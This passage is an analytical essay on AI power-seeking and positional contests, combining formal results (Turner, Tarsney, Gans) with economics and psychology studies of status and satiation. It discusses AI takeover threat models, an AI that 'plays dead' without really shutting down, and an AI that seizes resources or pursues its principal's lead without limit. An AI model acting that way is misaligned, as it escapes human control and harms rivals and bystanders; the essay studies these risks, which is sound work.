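This result is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others around them. Thorstad complains that they offered no extended argument for the conjecture.

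Thorstad also doubts that counting reward assignments can predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward assignments now favour Dreamland over the room. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy fix for the danger. If they wouldn't, because they would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. He adds that an agent could not easily have ended up with just any rearrangement of its values. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but this doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her.

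These are good objections to forecasts about systems whose goals nobody knows. They are weaker against a system whose principal has told it to keep them ahead of their rivals, because the goal is known and we can work out what would serve it. Thorstad expects advanced systems to have scruples about how they carry out instructions. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it would act, and keeping a company ahead seldom requires anything so obviously monstrous.

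Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and he draws the agent's utility function at random. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, though it may be indifferent. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent can improve on its best previous option whatever it wants, so it will almost certainly choose the wider range and will take at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might have this effect, but Tarsney warns that this is quite an idealisation.

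Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that if an agent gains options without losing any or giving up anything else, the best expected value it can attain cannot fall, but it need not rise. A chess player who can already force checkmate gains nothing from an extra queen. They also point out that in practice acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response, so it seldom just adds options. This is a serious qualification for a leader, since rivals who see a new arsenal may build their own.

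Agents with different goals may also want different kinds of power. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, three runners are equally likely to finish first, second or third. One of them can either rule out one finishing place, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one place to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Raising the chance of first place is better if the runner wants to win, but ruling out third place is better if the runner only wants to avoid coming last. A general ranking of the two powers therefore cannot predict the runner's choice without some information about the goal.

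Tarsney concludes that the idea of convergent power-seeking may predict little in a world of many comparable powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. He leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also try to take it from others. Friends ordering pizza can each have complete power over the toppings if everyone would defer to whoever spoke up. This arrangement is impossible with rank goals, because two agents can't both have the power to guarantee that they will be first.

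Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that, for nearly optimal agents with a known reward function, a small enough change hardly delays shutdown unless it creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. The agent may then "play dead" in that state and never really shut down. Small price changes are also harmless in the *R*/(*R* + 1) example, where a 1% fall raises the leader's holdings by only about 0.5%. But a developer who saw the system stop at 99 units would learn little about where it would stop if resources became a million times cheaper.

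### Fear of rivals and love of being first

The same calculation can compare a leader who wants to stay ahead out of fear with one who enjoys being first. Let *t* be the probability that a rival attacks. Suppose the frightened leader avoids harm with probability 1 − *t*/(*R* + 1), and each unit again costs 0.0001. If an attack is certain, the leader stops at 99 units, as in the earlier example. If a treaty with good inspections cuts the chance of attack to 1%, the leader stops at 9. Below a chance of about 1 in 5,000, even a single unit isn't worth buying. The leader who enjoys being first still wants 99 units after the treaty, because a rival that has promised not to attack can still get richer.

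A ruler who wants to be first might settle for a grand title or for leadership in another field, but neither would protect the country of a ruler who fears invasion. Raising the price of resources restrains both rulers, because each weighs the benefit of another unit against its cost. At a price of 0.01 per unit, the status-seeker would also stop at 9 units.

One way to tell whether a leader wants safety or wants to be first is to offer equality with reliable protection. A leader who only wants safety should be willing to accept the offer, and one who wants to be first should not. The test is hard to run because reliable protection may not be available, many leaders have both motives, and those who want status have good reason to say they are afraid, since fear is a more respectable excuse for an arms build-up.

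Delegation to an AI system can turn a goal of being safe into a goal of staying ahead. A frightened government might tell its system to "keep us ahead" without explaining that it wants to be safe. If the system follows the instruction literally, a treaty that ends the danger gives it no reason to stop, and it will keep acquiring resources for as long as a more secure lead justifies what it takes to get them.

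## How rivals with relative goals drive each other's spending

When a leader builds up a reserve, rivals who also care about their standing will respond, and then the leader has to respond to them. The economist Robert Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, describes how this works among job candidates. One arrives at the interview in an expensive tailored suit, which makes the others look a little shabbier, so they buy expensive suits too. Each candidate's chance of getting the job is then what it was at the start, but they all have less money. If only one candidate went back to a cheap suit, that candidate's chances would fall, so the spending stays high even if they all regret it.

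### Positional externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it. Frank calls it a positional externality when new purchases change the context in which people judge what others already own. The tailored suit makes the other suits less useful at an interview, though it does not damage them.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that such a race occurs only if relative position matters more for some goods than for others. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But offered four weeks' holiday where others have six, or two weeks where others have one, most say they would take the four weeks. Relative position therefore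 matters more for houses than for holidays, and Frank concludes that people buy too much housing and take too little leisure. If position mattered equally for both, there would be no race, because whoever gained standing from a bigger house would lose as much from shorter holidays. Likewise, two countries overspend on weapons because a country that falls behind in weapons could lose its independence, while falling behind in consumption is only unpleasant. Frank had proved the result formally in 1985.

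This kind of restraint works only if getting ahead in one respect means falling behind in another. Someone who works longer to pay for a bigger house gives up holidays, but wouldn't have to if an AI system earned the money.

The spending can also spread far beyond the people who start it. When the very rich build bigger houses, the slightly less rich revise their idea of an acceptable house, then the people just below them do the same, and so on down the income scale. Frank calls this an expenditure cascade. It can reach middle-class families, though few of them compare their houses with a billionaire's. Even a family with no interest in the size of its house may have to spend more on housing, because in the United States the better schools tend to be where houses cost more.

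### What happens when everyone's income rises

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, modeled a whole population competing in this way. Each person divides their income between ordinary goods and one positional good, and cares about both consumption and their rank in spending on the positional good. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own spending, everyone spends more on the positional good than is efficient.

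A small example of the same type shows why. Suppose incomes range evenly from 50 to 100, and utility is the logarithm of ordinary consumption plus rank, which runs from 0 for the poorest person to 1 for the richest. The poorest person can't outrank anyone and spends nothing on status. Everyone else spends all their income above 50 on it, so they all consume exactly 50. Status spending ranges evenly from 0 to 50, so spending one more unit would move a person past a fiftieth of the population but use up a fiftieth of their consumption. The gain and loss in utility are equal, so nobody has a reason to change. The richest person has twice the income of the poorest but consumes no more, and everyone has the same rank that their income alone would have given them.

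If everybody's income rises by 50, incomes range from 100 to 150. In the new equilibrium, the richest person spends about 82 on status instead of 50, and the person in the middle spends about 45 instead of 25. This fits Hopkins and Kornienko's finding that almost everyone spends more on conspicuous consumption in a richer society. In the working-paper version (2002), they also found that people spend a higher proportion of their income on the positional good.

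They also found that utility is lower at each income level in the richer society. This compares people with the same income, who rank lower when others are richer, so it does not mean that growth makes people worse off. In the example, someone with an income of 100 is at the top of the original society and at the bottom of the richer one. At the bottom they consume twice as much because they spend nothing on status, but the extra consumption adds only 0.69 to their utility and the lost rank takes away 1. People who keep the same rank gain. The person in the middle, for instance, now consumes about 80 instead of 50.

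Even people who keep their rank can end up worse off if incomes move closer together, because a little extra spending then overtakes many rivals. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) shows that raising everyone's income makes everyone better off if incomes stay at least as widely spread. But raising the incomes of the poorest intensifies competition, and people in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes rise too. Suppose that incomes in the example range from 90 to 110 instead of from 50 to 100. Income is higher at every rank, but the richest person now spends about 64 on status and has 46 left, down from 50.

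How much of this spending is wasted depends on where it goes. Xiao finds that if a seller of status divides its revenue equally among its customers, the customers do best on average when each competes for a separate tier, because status then goes to those who value it most and everyone gets some money back. Rivals who spend on weapons get none of that money back.

In Hopkins and Kornienko's 2004 model, people in effect compare themselves only with those below them, so higher spending at the top doesn't affect anyone below. Hopkins notes in *Cardinal Sins?* (2021) that this conflicts with studies in which the spending of the rich does affect other people's. He therefore models people who care how far their spending is from that of others. If they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, they spend more whenever anyone else does, richer or poorer. If they dislike being ahead as well as being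 behind, most of them still spend more when richer people do, but less when poorer people do.

A loss of standing provokes a response only if the rival's gain makes another unit worth more than before. With a gap goal, *x* − *y*, each unit is worth one regardless of what the rival has. An AI system with this goal would already be acquiring every unit worth the resources it takes, so a rival's gain would give it no reason to speed up. A system with a rank goal might do very little until a rival came close, and then respond with most of its resources.

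### A contest between two equals

With only two rivals, it is possible to work out exactly how much of their wealth a contest absorbs. Suppose A and B each have wealth *W*. A spends *e* on the contest and consumes the rest, *c* = *W* − *e*, while B spends *e*′. A's chance of winning is *e*/(*e* + *e*′), so a rival who spends twice as much as the other wins two times out of three. If winning is worth *s* and consumption is worth *v*(*c*), A's expected utility is

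*s* · *e*/(*e* + *e*′) + *v*(*W* − *e*).

The same formula fits a share goal if *e*/(*e* + *e*′) is A's share of the total and not its chance of winning. One more unit of spending raises that fraction at the rate *e*′/(*e* + *e*′)², and costs A the marginal utility of consumption, *v*′(*W* − *e*). A does best where the benefit and the cost are equal:

*s* · *e*′/(*e* + *e*′)² = *v*′(*W* − *e*).

B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount. Setting *e*′ = *e* turns the left-hand side into *s*/(4*e*), which gives

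*s*/(4*e*) = *v*′(*W* − *e*).

Now suppose consumption is worth *b* · ln(*c*), so that its marginal utility is *b*/*c*. Then *s*(*W* − *e*) = 4*be*, and

*e* = *W* · *s*/(*s* + 4*b*).

Each rival spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, however rich the two of them are. If *s* = *b*, the fraction is 20%.

The rivals can reach this point by replying to each other. Suppose both have 100 and *s* = *b* = 1. If B spends 1, A's best reply is to spend about 8.6. B's best reply to that is about 17.9, and A's best reply to 17.9 is nearly 20. Once both spend 20, neither gains by changing. Each wins half the time, as they would if both spent 1, but each has 80 left to live on instead of 99.

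The result is very different if people satisfy their absolute wants faster. Suppose consumption is worth −*b*/*c*, which rises towards a ceiling of zero. Its marginal utility is *b*/*c*², so with *s* = *b* = 1 the condition becomes *c*² = 4*e*. Since *e* = *W* − *c*, this means *c*² + 4*c* − 4*W* = 0, and therefore

*c* = 2√(1 + *W*) − 2.

At *W* = 1, each rival consumes 0.83 and spends 0.17 on the contest. At *W* = 100, each consumes 18 and spends 82. The table compares this case with one where the value of consumption is logarithmic and one where it is 2√*c*, which describes a person whose wants are slower to satisfy.

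| Wealth of each rival | Share spent if consumption is worth 2√*c* | Share spent if it is worth ln(*c*) | Share spent if it is worth −1/*c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 20% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 20% | 98% |

In the last column, the rivals are running out of other good uses for their money. Someone who already consumes 100 could gain at most 0.01 from any amount of further consumption, while winning is still worth 1. Once their absolute wants are satisfied, rivals therefore have more to spend on the contest. Keynes hoped that people who had solved the economic problem would turn to leisure, but rivals may instead put nearly everything they have into the contest.

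The contest takes a growing share of wealth only if the marginal utility of consumption falls faster than 1/*c*. If it falls more slowly, as it does when utility is 2√*c*, the share shrinks, but each rival's spending still rises from 0.22 to 25 over the range in the table.

Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, study a more general version, which they call a privilege contest because the prize is something like prestige, with no money value. They prove that when both rivals' wealth rises equally, the rivals' total spending rises. In their model, a number *m* measures how decisive spending is, so that someone who spends twice as much as a rival has odds of winning of 2^*m* to 1. They cite estimates by Hwang of about 0.7 for battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for battles in the Second World War. By those figures, twice the effort gave odds of about 1.6 to 1 in the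 earlier battles and nearly 11 to 1 in the later ones. In the logarithmic case above, raising *m* from 1 to 2 raises the fraction each side spends from 20% to 33%.

Schroyen and Treich find the opposite for what they call an ability contest, where people compete for money through their own physical or mental effort. When both rivals in such a contest get richer, they try less hard because they need the prize less. So wealth makes rivals compete harder when they compete by spending money but can't buy the prize outright. Capable AI systems might bring some ability contests closer to privilege contests by letting contestants buy work they used to do themselves.

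### What stops the spending

Spending stays limited if the prize is fixed and each unit spent has a real cost. Suppose a unit of consumption is always worth 1. The equilibrium condition is then *s*/(4*e*) = 1, so each rival spends a quarter of the prize's value. Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, whether they own a thousand or a billion. With *N* rivals and a prize worth *V*, each spends (*N* − 1)*V*/*N*², and the total is always less than *V*.

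Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, tested this prediction with students in groups of three, who bid for a prize of 180 tokens. According to the formula, each should bid 40, whatever their budget. The average bid was about 46 when students had 90 tokens to bid with, 70 when they had 180, and 46 when they had 540. Baik and colleagues suspected that students with a lot of tokens cared less about winning more tokens, so they gave another set of students 180 tokens to bid with and a one-off payment of 360 that they couldn't bid. Their average bid was about 47, close to the average with the largest budget. It is encouraging that wealth reduced bidding for money, but it may not reduce people's desire to come first.

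The limit on spending also assumes that rivals choose how much to spend once, before they begin. In the dollar auction, a classroom game, players bid for a dollar and the runner-up also has to pay their own bid. If A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar, A can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if B gives up. B then has the same reason to go on. Players owe what they have already bid whether they stop or continue, so at each step they compare the whole prize with only the next small increase, and together they can spend far more than a dollar.

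A contest of that sort may end only when somebody runs out of money. Budgets can also restrain rivals who never run out, and Schroyen and Treich cite Che and Gale's result that budget limits lower total spending in a standard contest. But a budget does little to protect rivals' resources when they are willing to put 98% of them into the contest. It also only weakly limits AI systems that earn money while they compete.

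Rivals may instead find something else to be first at. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) agrees with Hirsch and Frank that competition for position becomes more prominent as societies get richer, but predicts, more hopefully, that markets will tend to break up the worst status contests into many competing hierarchies. This could ease competition for status, since people have a reason to offer new forms of status when others will pay a lot for it, but it would do little for countries that compete for military power.

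Both rivals would gain from an agreement to spend nothing and leave the result to chance, because each would still win half the time and would keep all its wealth. But when consumption is worth −1/*c*, this gain shrinks as they get richer, because they hardly need the money they would save. The agreement is worth 0.21 to each of them at *W* = 1, 0.045 at *W* = 100, and 0.005 at *W* = 10,000. The temptation to cheat doesn't shrink, because if one side spends nothing, the other can win for certain by spending almost nothing. This raises its chance of winning from a half to 1, which is worth 0.5 at any level of wealth. Very rich rivals therefore have little to gain from a truce, although they are using up 98% of what they own and other people may badly need it. Agreements between AI developers and taxes on status spending have to overcome this lack of interest.

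### When one side is far behind

So far the rivals have been equally rich. If one is poorer, it may decide that the contest isn't worth much effort, and the richer one can then reduce its effort too.

Suppose consumption is worth ln(*c*) and *s* = *b* = 1, but A has wealth *W* and B has *W*′. A's best spending *e* satisfies *e*′(*W* − *e*) = (*e* + *e*′)², and B's best spending *e*′ satisfies *e*(*W*′ − *e*′) = (*e* + *e*′)². Together these imply *e*′*W* = *eW*′, so both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth on the rivalry. If A is *k* times as rich as B, that fraction is *k*/(*k* + (1 + *k*)²). It is 20% when they are equally rich, 7.6% when A is ten times as rich, and about 1% when A is a hundred times as rich.

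Schroyen and Treich show that in a privilege contest, making the poorer side wealthier leads both sides to spend more. Making the richer side wealthier leads it to spend more but the poorer side to spend less. Helping a laggard catch up may therefore intensify the contest, even if there are other good reasons to do it.

Economists call the laggard's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad 2010) finds it in races, tugs-of-war, elimination tournaments and repeated fights over who holds a position. The effect helps explain why rivals often spend much less in total than the prize is worth. It can produce long peaceful periods, but it can also cause violent conflict in the early rounds, because an early lead is very valuable if it makes the other side give up. *To Fight or to Give Up?* similarly finds that two players who can watch each other's progress until a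 fixed deadline try hard while they are level, but their effort collapses soon after one takes the lead.

The discouragement effect isn't universal. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that in single-round contests, differences between rivals can raise or lower total effort, depending on the model. A rival who is behind and cares about rank may also take gambles or turn to sabotage instead of giving up.

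A leader may keep spending heavily even when its rival is discouraged. Suppose A has 10,000 and B has 100, but consumption is now worth −1/*c*. B spends only about 12% of its wealth, compared with 82% against an equal. A still spends about 77%, although it wins about 99.8% of the time, because more consumption is worth almost nothing to it and each extra unit spent still adds a little to its chance of winning. Being ahead stops a leader from spending only if it believes that more spending can't make its lead any safer, or if it has something else it wants.

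### Power as a relative good

In a contest for power over others, the loser may lose even what they didn't spend, which the rules of many other contests let them keep. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model of such a world, the "jungle" of Piccione and Rubinstein, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Seizing things uses up no resources, and the weak can't form alliances. Strength is therefore valuable only in relation to the strength of others.

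Gans adds to this world an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. He then has the AI start with no strength and spend resources to gain it. It takes resources from the weakest people and uses them to become strong enough to rob the next weakest, and so on. It eventually becomes stronger than everyone if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

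For example, suppose humans own 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest person at strength 0 to the strongest at 1. If reaching strength *y* requires spending 40*y*² units, even the last increase in strength gains the AI more than it spends, so the AI takes everything. If reaching strength *y* requires 100*y*² units, the AI does best at 0.5, where it has taken 50 units and spent 25 of them. But this calculation ignores the stronger half of humanity, who by the rules of the jungle can take everything the AI has. An AI that expected this would have no reason to stop at 0.5.

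Gans nevertheless argues that a superintelligent AI might refrain from seeking power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip AI can predict that such a specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal. The specialist would use all the resources it could seize to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore has the same problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It can safely switch on research AIs, which have no power and no reason to create a power specialist either. The paperclip AI then has to get its resources through voluntary trade.

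Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could avoid this problem by building a specialist whose goal is to hand over what it seizes. Like the agent whose goal is only ten paperclips, the specialist couldn't be certain that its job was finished, so it would have a reason to stay switched on and gather more power in case its maker needed it.

The assumption that self-improvement requires a *separate* AI is more doubtful, and Gans says his conclusion depends on it. If one system can become more powerful and keep its original goal, it has no disloyal specialist to fear and the danger returns. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments for AI risk suggest, because an AI that modifies itself also takes a risk. The modified system might have different goals and would then want to keep them. Salib allows that an AI might detect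 such a change in time, but doubts it would unless it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them rigorously. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

An AI can also become more powerful without creating a new kind of mind, by buying more processors, earning money or running more copies of itself. A paperclip maker's copies don't threaten it if they all want the same paperclips, but an AI that wanted *itself* to be the most powerful agent would be threatened by its copies, since each would want that too. Gans's argument may therefore work better for an AI that wants power for itself than for the paperclip maker he had in mind. It doesn't extend to an AI that wants its principal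 to be first, because its copies would all want the same principal to be first.

Gans also gives the paperclip AI no rival AI. Suppose it has 10 units, would get 100 if a loyal specialist seized everything, and would get nothing if the specialist were disloyal. It should leave the specialist off unless the chance of loyalty is more than 10%, and Gans in effect assumes that the chance is zero. If a rival has a 90% chance of seizing everything unless the AI acts first, leaving the specialist off is worth only 1 unit on average, so the AI should switch the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is more than 1%.

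Another of the jungle's rules, that no one can form alliances, makes it more dangerous than the real world. In the real world, weaker people and countries can band together, and an AI stronger than any one of them may not be stronger than all of them combined. If they can organise in time, the AI has more to lose from trying to seize things.

Gans concludes that if AIs do restrain themselves, a paperclip AI can't make humans worse off, because all trade with it is voluntary. But trade between two parties can harm a third who cares about relative position, as the candidate who buys a tailored suit harms the other candidates. A country whose rival grows rich by trading with an AI has as many resources as before but may be much less safe. Its government may then consider switching on a powerful system that it can't fully control, and it will accept a smaller chance of control the more it fears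 that the rival will act first.

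## What studies of people show about relative standing and having enough

In the contest formulas, how much rivals spend depends on how much they value winning compared with the other things they could buy. Ruinous contests over rank should therefore be rare if hardly anyone cares about being ahead. If most people always want more, an AI system working for almost anyone would keep acquiring resources. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much people care about being ahead and whether their wants have a limit, mostly with surveys and small laboratory games, and the results vary a good deal with the method.

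### Accepting less to have more than others

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while other people earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while other people earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income.

This choice gives a rough measure of how positional people's goals are. Under the mixed goal *x* − γ*y*, with incomes in thousands of dollars, the first world is worth 50 − 25γ and the second 100 − 200γ. The first is better if γ is above 50/175, or about 0.29, so half of the respondents chose as if their γ were above 0.29. That threshold is well below 1, the value for a pure gap goal, but well above 0, the value for indifference to what others have. *Standing in Others' Shoes*, a later survey experiment,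 uses an equivalent formula. Its respondents choose a society of strangers for an imaginary grandchild to live in, which should keep their feelings about particular people from affecting the answer.

Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays. The representative survey in Sweden also found leisure much less positional than income or cars, so the contrast isn't limited to Harvard. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine he expected people to judge visible things by comparison: "Clothespins don't matter," but "cars do." Visibility can't fully explain this, because colleagues can see a long holiday more easily than a salary. Looks and a supervisor's praise also help people win things that only some can have, such as a partner or a promotion.

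The choices were hypothetical, an obvious weakness, and respondents may have ignored the instruction about prices. In real life, someone who earns half as much as everyone else will lose the bidding for houses near good schools, so a person with purely absolute goals might sensibly prefer the $50,000.

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tried to avoid this problem by asking about status itself, which they define as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They brought 226 students into a laboratory in groups of five and had them rate one another on the basis of personality and other test scores. Each student then received invented feedback giving their own status as 4 or 6 out of 7 and the average status of the others as 4 or 6. Students who were told they had a 6 reported higher well-being when the others averaged 4 than when the others also averaged 6, though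 the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who were told that they and the others were at 6 reported no higher well-being than those told that they and the others were at 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students didn't care about their absolute level of status at all.

That goes too far. The experimenters had said that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise, and a 6 gives no advantage in becoming leader if everybody else has a 6 too. In a second study, 715 people recruited online each chose once between two groups. In one version, they could have a status of 5 where others averaged 6, or 4.5 where others averaged 4. People tended to prefer the group in which they would rank higher, even though everyone in it, including them, had less status. But the instructions described people of high status as those whose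 wishes others tend to follow. A group can't follow everybody's wishes when those wishes conflict, so some of these answers may reflect a desire to get one's way.

The desire for status seems very widespread. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the research in *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* and found signs of this desire in people of different cultures, ages, genders and personalities. They distinguish it from the desire for power or for financial success, so their findings are not evidence that nearly everyone wants to be richer than everyone else.

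### When the neighbours get richer

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) compared Americans' reports of their own happiness with average earnings in their area, rather than asking about hypothetical choices. Interviewers visited 8,944 people at home between 1987 and 1994 and asked them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours said they were less happy. Because the survey followed the same people over several years, Luttmer could check whether unhappy people had moved to richer places, and thinks this does not explain the result. Still, nobody assigned people to neighbourhoods at random, and richer areas can differ from poorer ones in many ways that affect happiness.

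The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes closer to an experiment because chance determines who lives next to a winner. Each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found that households without tickets that lived next door to winners later spent more on cars than other households without tickets, although their own income had not changed.

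This is good evidence that one household's purchases affect another's, but the reason may not be rivalry. A new car next door may remind people that their own is old, or they may learn about a model by talking to its owner. Nearly all of those who won a BMW sold it, presumably because they preferred the money, which is weak evidence against a general craving for visible luxury.

An experiment with an Indonesian bank separates the wish to be seen with something from the wish to use it. The bank's platinum credit card is purple with "Platinum" in large letters, and new customers need an income of about $35,500 a year to get one, over eight times the median for the bank's card customers. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) had the bank offer 835 customers either the platinum card or an ordinary-looking card with all the same benefits at the same price. The platinum card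 was accepted by 21.0% of those offered it, compared with 13.7% for the plain card, so roughly a third of the demand for the platinum card came from the card itself rather than its benefits. When the bank called back customers who had refused the plain card and offered them a 25% discount, acceptance rose by only 3.7 percentage points, about half the difference between the two cards.

In a separate set of 2,492 customers, platinum cardholders were also more likely to pay with the card in bars and restaurants, where other people could see it, although they didn't eat out more often than other customers. About half of those who used it in restaurants gave up a discount or cashback they would have earned with another of their cards.

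A further experiment tested what happens when a mark of distinction becomes more common. The bank offered existing platinum customers a "diamond" card that cost more and did nothing extra. It also told some of them, truthfully, that people with lower incomes could now get platinum cards. Of those who heard this news, 41% took the diamond card, compared with 22% of the others. A change in other people's holdings made people spend more to restore their own position, as the theory of positional externalities predicts. But only 93 customers took part, so if the two groups were about the same size, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 percentage points. Most of those who heard the news also did not take the new card.

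The final experiments suggest that remembering something you're proud of can partly replace status goods. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to write about an event that had made them proud, and the others to describe what they watched and read. Those who wrote about the proud event were less keen on gift certificates for luxury clothing. An earlier attempt with 167 of the bank's customers was too small to give a clear answer, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the result holds up, some of the desire for status goods is a desire for self-respect, which doesn't depend on having more than other people.

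### Paying to make others poorer

The studies so far are about getting ahead by acquiring things. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested levelling down, or reducing what others have. Most of their 116 participants were students, who played in groups of four and first earned money by betting. Two players in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, had larger stakes in every round and later received a gift worth £3. By then the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed and gaining no money by doing so.

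Even so, 62.5% of the players burned some of the others' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Raising the price of burning from 2 pence to 10 made no noticeable difference. Most players burned at least as much from the richest of the others as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second as from the third.

Either envy or a sense of fairness would produce this pattern. Unfavoured players were more inclined to destroy money from the arbitrary gifts than money from betting, a distinction an envious person would have no reason to make. Favoured players were more inclined to destroy the betting money. Zizzo and Oswald think the favoured players expected the unfavoured players to destroy their money and were retaliating in advance.

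Zizzo and Oswald discuss a flaw in the design. Nobody's balance could fall below zero, so a player who expected the others to burn all of their money could burn other people's at no cost. More than a quarter of the players who burned money ended up with nothing, though they had not burned significantly more than the other burners. The game may also have encouraged people to destroy money because its last stage offered little else to do.

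Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed a simpler game to separate the possible motives. They had 300 students in Brno play in pairs. Each player had 60 Czech crowns and could burn 30 of the partner's at no cost. Students then decided what to do if they knew that their partner had chosen to burn, and if they knew that their partner had not. In another part, the student had 30 crowns and the partner had 60 but no decision to make. Students can be sorted into types by their answers.

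| Type | Burns if the partner burns | Burns if the partner doesn't | Burns a richer partner who can't act | Share of students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | No | No | No | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Yes | No | No | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Yes | No | Yes | 6% |
| Spiteful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2% answered inconsistently. The spiteful type burns in every case, so it includes both people who enjoy doing harm and people who want to finish ahead. Anyone who cared only about the gap between the two players would be in this group, since burning was free and always moved the gap in their favour. Only five of the 300 students were in it. Half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents would accept a lower income to be ahead of others, but hardly any of these students would harm a peaceful stranger for the same advantage.

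The amounts were tiny, and a student who leaves a stranger's 30 crowns alone might behave differently if a company or a country were at stake. *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income*, a study of income and health in the United States, criticizes the "dubious external validity" of laboratory experiments in this field, meaning it is doubtful that their results carry over to ordinary life. The criticism also fairly applies to Zizzo and Oswald's result, and Staněk and colleagues' game at least shows that a high rate of burning doesn't necessarily mean much spite.

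The 45% who would burn only in response to burning are the more worrying group. They will do damage if they expect it from the other side, even though they don't want to be ahead, as a government might arm because it fears invasion. Staněk and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the motive. Lowering people's expectations of harm should restrain reciprocal players but might not restrain spiteful ones.

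### How much money people want for an ideal life

Someone can care about relative standing and still reach a point where they have enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples on six continents to find out how many have such a point. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", without worrying about whether it was realistic, and chose the lottery they would most like to win (method described in Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. Every lottery had the same odds, so nobody had a reason to choose a smaller prize because it was more likely or would take less work.

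Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that under 25% of participants overall chose the top prize of $100 billion. The share ranged from 8% to 39% by country. Almost 40% of Indonesian participants chose it, compared with fewer than 20% in the United Kingdom. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

People who wanted the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, socioeconomic status and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference. More people chose the maximum in countries with a stronger focus on group life and more acceptance of inequality. China was an exception, according to *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, Bath Spa University's press release about the study, because it has both features but few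 people there wanted the maximum.

These results are hard to reconcile with the textbook claim that everyone's wants are unlimited, but they do not show exactly how many people are insatiable. Suppose someone would get no benefit from money beyond $10 million. The top prize would still do them no harm, since they could give the rest away. An economist who assumes that extra money is never bad would predict that this person is indifferent between $10 million and $100 billion and might choose either. So some of those who chose the top prize may have had satiable goals. Those who chose less must either have thought that enormous wealth would spoil their lives or have answered a slightly different question, about how much an ideal life requires.

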